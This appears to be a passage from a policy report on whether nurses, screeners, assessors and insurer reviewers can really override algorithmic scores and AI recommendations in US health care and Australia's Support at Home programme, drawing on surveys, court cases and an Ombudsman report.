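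That calculation is too harsh on the screeners, because it assumes they should have investigated every call with a correct "mandatory" label. The score predicted only whether a child would later be removed from home or reported again. Screeners also had to consider what the caller told them and whether somebody had recently investigated the family, so closing a high-scoring call could be sensible. Many of the faulty scores were only slightly wrong, which made them hard to detect but less likely to mislead anyone.

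De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the screeners did well because they could still open the county's records, where the correct information remained. They had also learned to do the job before the tool existed, and people hired later might not have been as good at questioning it. The software displayed a score without explanation. Showing the inputs might have exposed the fault, but it might also have persuaded screeners they didn't need to check the records.

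The screeners closed about a third of the calls that the tool labelled mandatory, even though each of those decisions required a supervisor's consent. A permission rule can therefore leave room for overrides if supervisors are available and willing to agree.

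## Whether staff who are allowed to override can do so

Many nurses describe having much less freedom to override than the call screeners in Allegheny County had. Some follow AI recommendations they believe are wrong even when their hospital says they may refuse, because refusing takes time, attracts a manager's attention or depends on a doctor who is busy.

### Two surveys of nurses

National Nurses United surveyed its members between 18 January and 4 March 2024 and received more than 2,300 responses. Several of the survey's percentages cover only nurses whose employers used a particular kind of tool, so the denominators differ.

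| What nurses reported | Share | Share of whom |
|---|---|---|
| They don't trust their employer to put patient safety first when it introduces AI | 60% | All respondents |
| Their employer uses an algorithm to set acuity scores | 50% | All respondents |
| Their own assessments don't match those acuity scores | 69% | Nurses whose employer uses such an algorithm |
| They cannot change software-generated assessments, such as pain scores | 29% | Nurses in facilities where devices capture images and sound from patients |
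| They cannot modify scores for likely outcome, complications or discharge | 40% | Nurses in facilities that use such scores |

Only half the respondents worked with an acuity algorithm, so the 69 percent who disagreed with it are about a third of everyone surveyed. The union did not publish how many nurses the 29 and 40 percent figures are based on, so those figures can't be converted to shares of all respondents.

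Later accounts dropped these distinctions. Healthcare Brew presented the 40 percent as a share of all respondents. Hwang, in the union's own magazine, gave the 29 percent directly after the acuity figures and described it as the share of nurses who could not override AI determinations in general. Neither figure concerns acuity scores. The union reported how many nurses disagreed with those scores, but not how many could change them.

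All the respondents belonged to a union that was campaigning on the issue, and the same press release called for an immediate pause on AI in health care. Nurses with a grievance were probably more likely to answer. "Unable to modify" could also mean, for example, that the field was locked, that hospital policy prohibited changes or that nobody had shown the nurse which button to use.

In an earlier survey of 1,042 nurses by the union, 24 percent said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interests, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Of those roughly 250 nurses, 17 percent said they could override the algorithm, 31 percent said they could not, and 34 percent said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor.

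Black Book Research, a commercial firm, polled 202 nurses in August 2026 and found that 38 percent felt safe overriding AI, according to TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI*. Even if the firm had picked these nurses at random, the margin of error would be about seven points either way. The other 62 percent did not necessarily feel unsafe, since some may have been unsure or never have tried. The survey's questions about what happens to nurses who disagree with AI are more useful.

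### Waiting for a doctor's approval

Melissa Beebe and UC Davis Medical Center gave the Wall Street Journal different accounts of whether she could have ignored the sepsis alert for her patient with leukaemia. Beebe said she needed a physician's approval and could face discipline if she overrode the alert and was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, although this put him at risk of infection and added to his costs. The sepsis test was negative.

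The hospital told the newspaper that drawing blood after an alert was recommended but not required. It said that a nurse who felt strongly that the draw made no sense should use her judgement and contact the physician, and that nobody faced discipline for overriding an algorithm unless the override was "blatantly against standards of care".

Both accounts could be honest. A nurse told to use her judgement and contact the physician may reasonably conclude that she needs the physician's agreement. The hospital's statement also leaves open what she should do if the physician doesn't call back. Complying is tempting in a case like this because one unnecessary blood test does limited harm, while refusing means a telephone call and perhaps an awkward meeting. But a ward that complies with every false alert will do many unnecessary blood tests.

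UC Davis could remove much of the doubt by telling nurses in writing that they may decline the blood test and inform the physician afterwards. If it doesn't want to allow that, it should stop describing the protocol as optional.

### Paperwork and dashboards

In the Black Book survey, 57 percent of nurses said they had to produce extra documentation to explain exceptions, and 58 percent said they spent more time explaining their decisions to managers or to quality, IT and compliance staff. Hospitals have good reason to ask for explanations, but a nurse who rejected 15 false alerts in a shift and took two minutes to document each would spend half an hour on them. If accepting an alert needed no explanation, she could avoid that work by accepting them all. A hospital could reduce the work by letting one recorded reason, such as "leukaemia", cover the same alert for the rest of the patient's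 stay.

People who design these forms may not see the problem. In *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, Goettl, the chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, told Hagland (2026) that a hospital redesigning its emergency department should involve a nurse who works in triage as well as specialists in nursing software. A triage nurse knows what happens when an alert arrives in the middle of an assessment, which a specialist may not know even if they understand how the alert moves through the record system.

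Managers can also use the records against the people who create them. In a Black Book poll of nurses, 51 percent said their employers used AI-derived data in performance reviews or coaching, and 55 percent said dashboards replaced direct discussion of the clinical context. When a nurse departs from a protocol for a good reason, a manager may therefore see only that the nurse missed a target.

Some nurses hide their disagreement. In the same survey, 52 percent had changed the timing of their documentation or the order of care to avoid negative flags, 49 percent used workarounds to reduce alerts, and 33 percent were less willing to report a near miss. A workaround may leave no record of an override, so a hospital could mistake a low override rate for satisfaction with the tool.

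Kaiser Permanente's telephone advice nurses describe similar pressure, although they are resisting a performance measure rather than a clinical recommendation. In The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026), seven current and former nurses said that managers routinely criticised those who spent more than 15 minutes on a call, and that call length affected their monthly scores. One nurse wanted to comfort an elderly woman who had just learned she had terminal cancer, but held back for fear of a reprimand. Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, a nurse and union steward, stayed on the line for more than an hour with a suicidal man until police arrived, knowing the call would raise her average for weeks.

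Kaiser denied using average call time to assess performance. Sanchez said she had not seen anyone fired over long calls. But nurses who believe a manager is tracking their call times may cut calls short even if the employer never punishes anyone.

### Late in a shift

Overriding a recommendation usually takes more thought than agreeing with it, and thinking is harder when people are tired. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the best figures on this, from a four-week trial with 1,138 patients. Doctors in one unit of a busy emergency department could consult SHAKED, a decision support system built on several large language models. The odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28 percent with each additional hour on shift. At that rate, a doctor with a 70 percent chance of opening the tool at the start of a shift would have about a 25 percent chance six hours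 later. Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, so bad advice was probably not the reason.

The trial measured whether doctors opened an optional tool, not whether they overrode it. Still, it suggests that staff skip what is easiest to skip as the hours pass, and the easiest course depends on the software. They can ignore a tool they have to open or close a pop-up with one click. If departing from a protocol requires a doctor's approval, complying is easier. Fatigue could therefore lead staff on the same ward to override one tool too often and another too rarely.

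Some policies require nurses to spend time evaluating alerts even when they are free to reject them. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser's hospital in Modesto, told Scientific American that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false, but that bedside staff had to evaluate every one, which took them away from patients they already knew were at high risk. Kaiser said that it rigorously tests its monitoring tools and that decisions remain with care teams.

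### Scores and schedules that stay in force

Nurses who prevail in a disagreement about a patient's care can still be overruled on staffing. Michael Kennedy, a neurological intensive care nurse in San Diego and a member of National Nurses United, described this problem to Coda's Isobel Cockerell. Nurses at Kennedy's hospital used to fill in a questionnaire about each patient, which covered details such as how many medicines the patient needed and how staff had to give them. The hospital used the answers to rate the patient as low, medium or high need, and a ward with many high-need patients got more nurses.

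In 2018 the hospital bought a program from Epic, the health record company, that calculated acuity from the patient's chart, and nurses lost control of the score. A patient might score 240, but there were no cut-offs to show nurses whether that was high. Kennedy said they could no longer use a rating to argue that a patient needed a nurse's full attention.

Staff scheduling raises the same problem. It is a main subject of *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report published in November by the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre. The report opens with Susan, a fictional nurse based on several nurses' experiences. She spends all week looking for someone who can override the scheduling system, finds no one, and works a shift she had asked not to work. The report then examines three real products in depth: Timpani, which schedules nurses at the hospital chain HCA Healthcare;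 Oxevision, which monitors patients by camera; and Epic's charting tools.

The interviews involved 16 nurses in six states, in eight focus groups held between April and June, according to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026). About 60 nurses attended a later workshop. All the participants belonged to National Nurses United, and none of those interviewed used Oxevision. Wells and Park acknowledge that they can't tell how common these experiences are.

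The real account closest to Susan's comes from "Luke" (a pseudonym), a psychiatric nurse in Missouri. He said that nobody at his facility could change the schedules Timpani published. A team in Nashville controlled them, and staff could reach that team only through the app. HCA replied that nursing leaders at its hospitals can change or override schedules when patients' needs require it. It also said that comments from 16 people affiliated with a union were a poor way to judge a tool it uses in more than 130 hospitals.

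HCA's own magazine partly supports the company's account. Kalli Lynch, who coordinates a neonatal intensive care unit in Tennessee, told HCA Healthcare that Timpani makes schedule changes easier because she can enter them from anywhere. But Lynch draws up schedules, unlike Luke, who receives them. It's possible that someone at Luke's hospital had the power to change his schedule and that nobody had told him who.

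HCA could help settle the matter by publishing how often local leaders change Timpani's schedules and how many requests they refuse. It has instead reported that nurses get 98 percent of their shift preferences. That figure doesn't show whether shifts had enough nurses, and understaffing is the union's main complaint. In a separate union survey of 256 Timpani users, nurses said the software made understaffed shifts more likely, according to WUSF's *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm* (2026). The survey relied on nurses' impressions rather than staffing records. Palantir, which helped HCA build Timpani, has called the union's claims baseless.

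### How jurors judge a doctor who overrides and errs

Fear of being sued can discourage staff from overriding an AI recommendation even when their employer supports overrides. A panel convened by the American Nurses Association (2026) listed unclear liability among the main risks of AI in nursing, but most of the experiments are about doctors.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The researchers varied whether an AI had also read the scan, what it had found and whether participants learned how often it made mistakes. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain case:

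| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist missed the bleed, with no mention of AI | 56% |
| The radiologist and the AI both missed it | 50% |
| Both missed it, and participants learned how often the AI's all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed, but the radiologist did not | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but the share of participants who blamed the radiologist was almost 20 percentage points higher when the AI's finding was correct. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants who saw the AI's error rates were again less severe in judging a radiologist who had disagreed with it. Bernstein suggested that people tend to assume AI is always right until told otherwise.

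An AI may recommend treatment that differs from standard care, and legal scholars had argued that doctors who followed such advice would increase their liability. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults. In its scenarios, an AI recommended either standard or non-standard care, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) summarises the US experiments as suggesting the opposite of what the scholars had argued, with lay jurors more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting AI advice.

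A radiologist who doubts an AI's finding has to decide before anyone knows who is right, and she can be blamed whether she overrides it or agrees. If she overrides it and is wrong, the finding becomes evidence against her, and *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep AI findings permanently on the stored images. If she agrees and both are wrong, she may still be blamed, as half the participants blamed the radiologist even when the AI had also missed the bleed. A nurse in Beebe's position may also face retaliation from her employer. Anti-retaliation bills address that risk but don't cover malpractice claims.

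The experiments probably exaggerate the problem in one respect, because every scenario ended in harm. In practice, many overrides are correct and give patients no reason to sue. Real jurors also hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, which might strengthen or weaken the effect of an AI's finding.

Changing how a doctor works with the software may reduce the risk of being blamed for an override. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up experiment by Bernstein's team, in which 282 participants blamed a radiologist less for rejecting a correct AI finding if the radiologist had read the scan first without the AI and then again with it. According to AJMC (2026), this might not help when the AI misses the abnormality. Recording their own judgement first may also protect staff from being misled by the AI, which gives hospitals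 a second reason to require it.

### A score that nurses helped to check

UCLA Health has handled disagreement over acuity scores more openly than the hospitals in the nurses' complaints. It introduced a workload acuity tool in 2021 and has since collected 15,000 nursing surveys to test it. Each year, nurses rank their patients from most to least difficult and compare their own view with the tool's score. UCLA Health's *Nurses’ feedback drives evolution of workload acuity tool* reports that 174 of 1,467 surveys from bedside nurses in early 2024, or about 12 percent, showed mismatches that needed review.

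For the first time, the hospital asked nurses to investigate the mismatches, and 26 volunteered. They read the patients' charts and found late or missing documentation, treatments that had already finished, patients who had just moved, and unrecorded psychosocial care. Several of these were problems with the records, so adjusting the formula alone would not have fixed them.

The match rate fell from 98 percent in the first year to just under 90 percent. Ida Anderson, a nursing director, welcomed the fall as a sign that nurses had thought of more things they needed to document. The tool might also have become less accurate, but a hospital that treats disagreement as useful will at least find out.

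UCLA's 12 percent and the union's 69 percent can both be right, because UCLA counted patients and the union counted nurses. If about one score in eight is wrong, a nurse with five patients will have at least one wrong score on nearly half of her shifts, so she could easily tell a surveyor that her assessments don't match the computer's.

Annual feedback can improve the next year's scores, but it doesn't correct a wrong score during the current shift. Charge nurses at UCLA reduce the harm by using the score to help balance assignments, and the 2024 check found that they were distributing the work evenly. But if a low score has left the ward a nurse short, balancing assignments doesn't fill the gap, and somebody still needs the authority to call in another nurse.

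### What an outsider could check

To test a hospital's claim that its staff may override a tool, a regulator, union or journalist can start with the written policy but would have to look beyond it.

| What to check | Signs of a usable right | Signs of a right on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Policy and night-shift nurses agree on who may act and when | Managers call a protocol optional, but nurses think they need approval |
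| Who can change a score or schedule | A named person on site or on call, who answers quickly | A remote team that staff can reach only through an app |
| Effort | Overriding takes little more work than accepting | Accepting takes one click, and overriding takes a form and a telephone call |
| Effect | A corrected score changes the next staffing decision | The objection goes into a note, and the old score still sets staffing |
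| Use of the records | Reviewers examine accepted outputs as well as overrides | Managers count overrides in performance reviews |
| Timing | Staff reject wrong outputs throughout a shift | They stop rejecting them when the ward is busy or the shift is nearly over |
| After a mistake | Investigators consider the tool's error rate and the nurse's workload | Investigators ask only why the nurse disagreed |
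| Feedback | The hospital can list dated changes that followed complaints | It collects complaints but can't name a change |

Hospitals can answer many of these questions from audit logs, staffing records and personnel files, though they may not want to share them. An outsider without those records can ask several night-shift nurses what they would do about an alert they thought was wrong, then ask their manager the same question.

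Independent clinicians with access to the records could identify a sample of wrong outputs and count how many of them staff rejected. For those that staff let stand, reviewers should ask whether anyone noticed the mistake. If nobody did, the hospital needs better training or a better tool. If staff noticed but followed the output anyway, their permission to override had little practical effect.

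## Care assessment tools whose results assessors cannot change

Melissa Beebe could ask a doctor for permission to depart from the sepsis alert. Some publicly funded home-care programmes are more restrictive and treat the software's result as the decision. An assessor who has just visited someone cannot replace the result, even if they think it is wrong.

In 2016, Arkansas adopted a care assessment tool whose results nurses could not change. The state's Medicaid programme pays for aides who help disabled and older people at home with tasks such as bathing and getting out of bed. Nurses used to assess each person and decide how many hours of help to approve. After the change, nurses still asked the assessment questions, but a fixed-rule algorithm sorted people into groups by their answers, and the group largely determined the hours. Some people with severe disabilities lost many hours of help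 a week although their condition had not improved.

Several of them sued. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary block on the algorithm in 2017, and the following year a trial judge struck down the rule behind it because the state had not given the public proper notice. Those rulings concerned procedure and did not establish that a nurse must make the final decision. The litigation also exposed mistakes in the software, including one in how it handled cerebral palsy that reduced some people's hours of care. A nurse assessing one of those people might have seen that the hours were too few but could not have increased them.

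### From a questionnaire to a budget

Australia introduced a similar rule nationwide on 1 November 2025, when it launched Support at Home, a federal programme that pays for help so older people can stay in their own homes. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2026) lists eight levels of ongoing care, each with a quarterly budget, and three short-term classifications, including one for people with three months or less to live.

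The eight levels ranged from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year in April 2026, according to the Hindustan Times analysis *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. Someone placed one level too low would lose between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. If an hour of care costs A$100, the loss is roughly one to four hours a week.

An assessor visits or telephones the older person and fills in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire. It contains 11 clinically validated tests, which the assessor uses where they apply. An algorithm then turns the answers into a funding level. Papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information describe three layers in the calculation:

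1. what the person is able to do;
2. how well their needs are already being met;
3. "compounding factors", which make their situation more complex than that of other people with similar abilities and support.

Two women who both need help to shower would look alike on the first layer. They would differ on the second if one lived alone and the other had a daughter at home who helped her every morning. A separate algorithm puts each person in a priority category, which affects how long they wait for the money.

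The department says the tool is not AI, and ANAO's *Aged care single assessment system*, a page from the national audit office, likewise calls it a rules-based algorithm. The third layer does use regression equations, whose weights usually come from data, so people probably didn't choose every number by hand. The distinction matters little to an assessor who disagrees with the result, but it could matter to a lawmaker. The final version of California's AB 2575, for example, covered only AI and might well have excluded a tool like this one.

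### What the 22,002 assessments could show

The department tried out the IAT for three months from April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. It then hired Taylor Fry, an Australian actuarial and analytics firm, to judge whether the data were good enough to build a classification system on.

Taylor Fry's review, which is among the department's released papers, mainly considered a system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without directly setting anyone's funding. The firm advised that it was prudent to run a new system this way for a while. It did not examine the model the department was building from the data, and it treated whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker as "out of scope". It also urged the department not to rely on its opinion alone.

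The review found gaps in the data. Fewer than 3 percent of participants (at most about 660 people) completed each of the scales for urinary incontinence, faecal incontinence and depression. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because most participants didn't meet the criteria for taking them. Assessors also rarely used the memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them how important these were.

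The firm understood that the department would test the model substantially before using it, and that the results would help decide how much final responsibility a person kept. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that officials later told a Senate hearing the government had decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove the override, more than a year before Support at Home began.

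Opponents say the algorithm was never trialled, while the department cites 22,000 trials. Both claims can be true, because the 2023 trial tested the questions and supplied data for the formula. It could not show how well the finished formula would set people's funding when no one could correct the result.

A stronger test would follow people after their assessments, record the care they needed and check whether those who received it did well. The Hindustan Times analysis found no public evidence that anyone had done this. Instead, experts had used people's answers to estimate how much support they would need. The analysis also warned that errors compound when a tool combines 11 separate tests. This is only partly true, because random errors can cancel out. Errors in the same direction do not, so a tool that consistently underestimated dementia, for example, would give thousands of people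 too little support.

### How assessors lost the override

Early guidance had promised assessors an override, according to Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. On 31 October 2025, the day before the programme started, the department told assessors in a message about the new manual not to use the override function to change someone's ongoing level, for instance from 3 to 4.

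Assessors could still use the override button to recommend short-term care or a nursing home, and the software prompted them for a reason. The department planned to monitor its use and to raise any improper overrides with the assessors' employers, though it promised to be "supportive and educational" at first. Nothing in the released papers suggests that the software blocked forbidden overrides. Australian assessors therefore lost the power to override mainly through an instruction, much as many American nurses do.

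| What the assessor thinks is wrong | What could happen under the November 2025 rules |
|---|---|
| An answer contains an error | The official who approves the assessment, called a delegate, can request a correction within 42 days |
| The person needs short-term care or a nursing home | The assessor can override the result and give a reason |
| The answers are right but the ongoing level is too low | The assessor must accept the level, and the older person can ask the department for a review within 28 days |

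The department based this on rule 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025, which defines the criteria for each level. It read the rule as allowing no ongoing level other than the algorithm's. Paul Scarr, an opposition senator who sits on the committee that scrutinises such rules, objected in a March 2026 speech that the rule does not mention overriding. He added that the committee had seen no suggestion that guidelines would forbid it (Scarr 2026, *Senate Speech*).

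Scarr's point shows that Parliament had little warning, but it doesn't refute the department's reading, because a rule that sets out exactly who qualifies for level 4 can exclude exceptions without mentioning them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, later agreed that the law gave assessors no authority to substitute their own decision.

HelloCare (2026) reported that Lynda Henderson, an aged-care consultant who served on the working group behind the IAT, called the outcome a fundamental betrayal of what the group had intended.

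### Why the government wanted one answer

The department's main reason was consistency, meaning that people with similar characteristics and needs should receive the same funding wherever they live and whoever assesses them. It also called this equitable and pointed out that aged-care money is limited. The general case for consistency is strong when many people share a budget, and more than 390,000 people had ongoing packages at the end of June 2026.

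The way Australia organises assessments strengthens the argument. In December 2024 the department awarded A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts to the organisations that carry them out. These organisations don't pay for the care their assessors recommend, so recommending more costs them nothing. The assessors also differ in training. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026) distinguishes clinical assessors, who can do comprehensive assessments, from non-clinical assessors, who do simpler home-support assessments. A government might reasonably hesitate to let every assessor override the result on clinical grounds.

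Officials also denied that they had abolished clinical judgement. Assessors use it when they choose which tests to give and how to record what they find. That discretion doesn't help when the algorithm produces the wrong result from accurate answers. The department's draft questions and answers for assessment organisations included the question of how anyone could know that the algorithm would apply the correct outcome once assessors lost their judgement. The reply began by citing the 22,000 assessments, although the review of those data had expressly excluded that question.

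The argument that money is limited is weaker than it looks, at least for the last financial year. Rebekha Sharkie, an MP from the small Centre Alliance party, told Parliament that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, replied that providers had been slower than expected to meet demand. One year's underspending doesn't show that the government could permanently afford higher levels of support for everyone. Still, a shortage of funds doesn't explain why someone with a badly wrong result had to keep it.

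As a less drastic option, the government could also have let clinical assessors change a level, while requiring a second signature for large increases and investigating any organisation that overrode the algorithm far more often than the rest. It had already built a system that recorded each override and the reason for it, and it planned to monitor how different organisations used overrides. Letting assessors change levels would have allowed some inconsistency, but it would also have given the department a running list of the conditions that the algorithm handled badly.

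People with motor neurone disease can lose the ability to walk, swallow and breathe within a few years, but the tool repeatedly underestimated how urgent their cases were. The government announced a separate priority pathway for them on 3 June 2026, seven months after the launch. Assessors who saw these patients in November could probably have flagged the problem in the first weeks if anyone had been collecting their disagreements with the tool.

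### Requests for review

According to *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a page by the opposition MP David Batt, officials told a Senate committee that older people asked for 989 reviews in the first five months, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. That is about 14 times as many per month. The increase doesn't prove that the new tool made 14 times as many mistakes, because the programme was new, the levels had changed and the algorithm was in the news, all of which would prompt people to complain.

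Even so, only a little over 1% of people assessed requested a review. This estimate is based on the more than 200,000 assessments the department completed in 2024–25, since at that rate it would complete about 83,000 in five months.

The department had finalised 606 of the 989 requests by early June 2026. Liao gives outcomes for 541 of them:

| Outcome | Requests | Share of the 541 |
|---|---|---|
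| Decision affirmed | 92 | 17% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 24% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 40% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 19% |

The department decided only the first two groups, 224 requests, on their merits, and it changed the result in 59 percent of them. That is 24 percent of all 541 requests, or 22 percent of 606 if the other 65 finalised requests left the decision in place. Opponents and defenders of the tool can therefore use the same table to argue that most reviews succeed or that most fail. None of these percentages measures how often the algorithm is wrong, because the people who ask for a review are not typical of everyone assessed.

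The withdrawals matter most for interpreting these figures. Some people may have withdrawn because the department fixed an error or arranged a new assessment, which would be a success for them. Others may have died, gone into a nursing home or given up. A regulator would need to know why people withdrew to judge whether the process works.

It is also unclear whether the 132 successful requests reflect faults in the formula. If the department's reviewers considered themselves bound by rule 81-10 as well, they could change a level when an answer was wrong or missing, but not when the formula gave a poor result from accurate answers. The successes would then mostly reflect faults in the assessments, and people whose answers were accurate would be among the 92 who lost, even if their level did not meet their needs.

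Asking for a review is harder when people can't see how the tool reached its result. According to the Hindustan Times analysis, families often don't know the reasoning behind the score. An 85-year-old who learns she is at level 3 has 28 days to explain in writing why that is wrong, without knowing which answer in the assessment kept her out of level 4.

### Changing the answers

In June 2026 the government responded to the criticism by letting assessors edit their entries, but the algorithm still decided the level. HelloCare, an Australian aged-care news site, dismissed the change as a "modest administrative fix".

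Editing works well when an answer is wrong. If an assessor recorded that a man can cook for himself and then learns that his late wife did all the cooking, the assessor should change the answer, which leaves a more accurate record than an override would. But suppose a woman with motor neurone disease can still walk to the bathroom today and almost certainly won't be able to in four months. Her answers are accurate, so to get her a higher level, the assessor would have to record a disability she doesn't yet have.

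An honest assessment then leaves her with too little care, so a sympathetic assessor falsifies the record to get her more. This also spoils the data that the department uses to refine the algorithm, because the falsified record makes the formula look correct.

The department has blamed wrong results on the people entering the answers. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* criticised it for forbidding assessors to correct the tool's mistakes and then holding them responsible for those mistakes. Monique Ryan, an independent MP, said the department had "missed the point". Assessors do make errors, and a formula can't correct for a careless interview. But blaming assessors for results they have no power to change comes close to what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

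On 2 July Rae promised a new form of human oversight that the government would design over the winter, according to *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026). Assessors would be able to escalate a result they considered wrong to the department. By October the government expected to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, 14 months after the programme began.

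This would finally let someone consider the woman's case on its merits. How much it helps will depend on how the department defines "exceptional", how quickly it answers and whether a refusal can be appealed. Craig Gear, who runs the Older Persons Advocacy Network, called the plan sensible but told Liao that the appeal pathways still needed clarifying. He also wanted the process to allow for needs that change after the assessment, as they do with a disease that gets worse every month.

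### What the Ombudsman found

Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, published a report on the IAT on 26 October 2026. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, because assessors could not change results they judged clinically inappropriate and the public could not find out how the tool converted answers into a level. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) gives the fullest summary of the report.

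The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong, though news coverage can easily suggest that it did. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reported Anderson as saying that many of the outcomes were inappropriate. He had complaints to draw on, and some may describe terrible mistakes, but complaints cannot show how often mistakes occur. His stronger finding was that the public had good reason to doubt whether the system treated people fairly or consistently.

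The inquiry had this limit from the start. In April, HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) criticised the Ombudsman's office for examining complaints about the tool rather than the tool itself. An ombudsman is well placed to judge whether an agency explained its decisions and understood its own law, but deciding whether thousands of frail people received the right level of care takes clinicians and a proper sample.

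Other critics have the same gap in their evidence. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. These could help reviewers find patterns, but providers earn more when their clients have larger budgets, and they have no reason to collect cases in which the tool was too generous. The Inspector-General of Aged Care does not have this financial interest. Its *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the IAT among several features of the programme that too often speed up older people's decline. The others include long waits and the structure of co-payments, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm comes from the tool.

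Anderson found that the department had not complied with two transparency recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier federal scheme that used an automated calculation to claim welfare debts many people did not owe. One called for a way to seek review, plain-language explanations, and public access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other called for a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

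He said the IAT would remain a technological "black box" unless the department became more open. A year earlier, a department official had written in an internal email that outside experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". The official meant that a person could follow the calculation, which is true of rules and regression equations. But in the same email, the official acknowledged that the published rules covered only the first two layers and left out the equations in the third. If people outside the department cannot see a formula, its simplicity does not make it easier to contest. The department published more about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, though Anderson said it was not yet clear whether experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

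The report also undercut two of the department's main defences. The department had given the impression that the trials and consultations it cited covered the current tool, but they had involved earlier versions of it and earlier legislation. It had also attributed errors to assessors without checking whether all of them held the clinical qualifications their contracts required, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays a report in The Guardian.

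People have compared the IAT with Robodebt from the beginning. Both involved secrecy and lacked a person with the power to intervene. The comparison is weaker on results, because investigators showed that Robodebt's method of calculating debts was wrong, but nobody has yet shown how often the IAT assigns the wrong level. An independent review of both algorithms is due to report in the first half of 2027. It could estimate how often the tool is wrong by having experienced clinicians assess a random sample of older people, including people who never complained, without seeing the tool's results, and then comparing their assessments with the tool's.

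### The bill to restore the override

The most important of Anderson's ten recommendations was to change the law so that the delegates who formally approve assessments could substitute their own decision when the tool's result was clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to its narrower escalation route.

The Senate had already passed a bill with a similar aim on 2 July, according to The Greens' *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The Greens, the conservative Coalition and independent senator David Pocock sponsored the bill, and the governing Labor Party opposed it. The bill would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used. Anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who believed the result was wrong would be entitled to a new assessment.

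As Aged Care Insite describes the bill, assessors could overturn a result if they believed the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority. An override that can only raise a result protects the people with most to lose. It also raises spending, even if assessors are right every time, because results that are too generous would stand. The government's fear about cost is therefore reasonable, and the bill's supporters could answer it better if the power came with published figures on how often each organisation used it.

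The bill also needed to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority, and it had not become law by November. That month, the Senate committee examining Support at Home issued an interim report. One of its 19 recommendations was that the government immediately change the law so that clinicians could override the algorithms during an assessment. Labor's senators declined to take a position before the final report, which the committee has postponed until November 2027.

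## Whether insurers' human reviewers depart from the algorithm

Unlike Australia's assessors, the physicians who review denials for US insurers can change their tool's result. Federal and state rules require a qualified person to handle most medical denials, and insurers cite this requirement when critics accuse them of letting software decide. The review protects patients only if reviewers sometimes disagree with the software, and insurers don't publish how often that happens. The best evidence comes from lawsuits against three insurers, a Senate investigation and the records of a Medicare pilot.

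### From a prediction to the end of coverage

nH Predict forecasts how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay. It belongs to naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth bought in 2020. STAT, the health news site that first exposed the tool's role in denials, reported in 2023 that it takes in details such as age, diagnosis, living situation and physical function. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter article critical of the industry, the software compares each new patient with about six million earlier ones to estimate the days of care.

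Besides a number of days, the algorithm's output includes the patient's likely gains in function, the help they will need at home, their risk of returning to hospital and where similar patients went next, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing from February. Much of this is useful for planning. If a patient will probably leave in two weeks, somebody can order a walking frame and arrange home care now.

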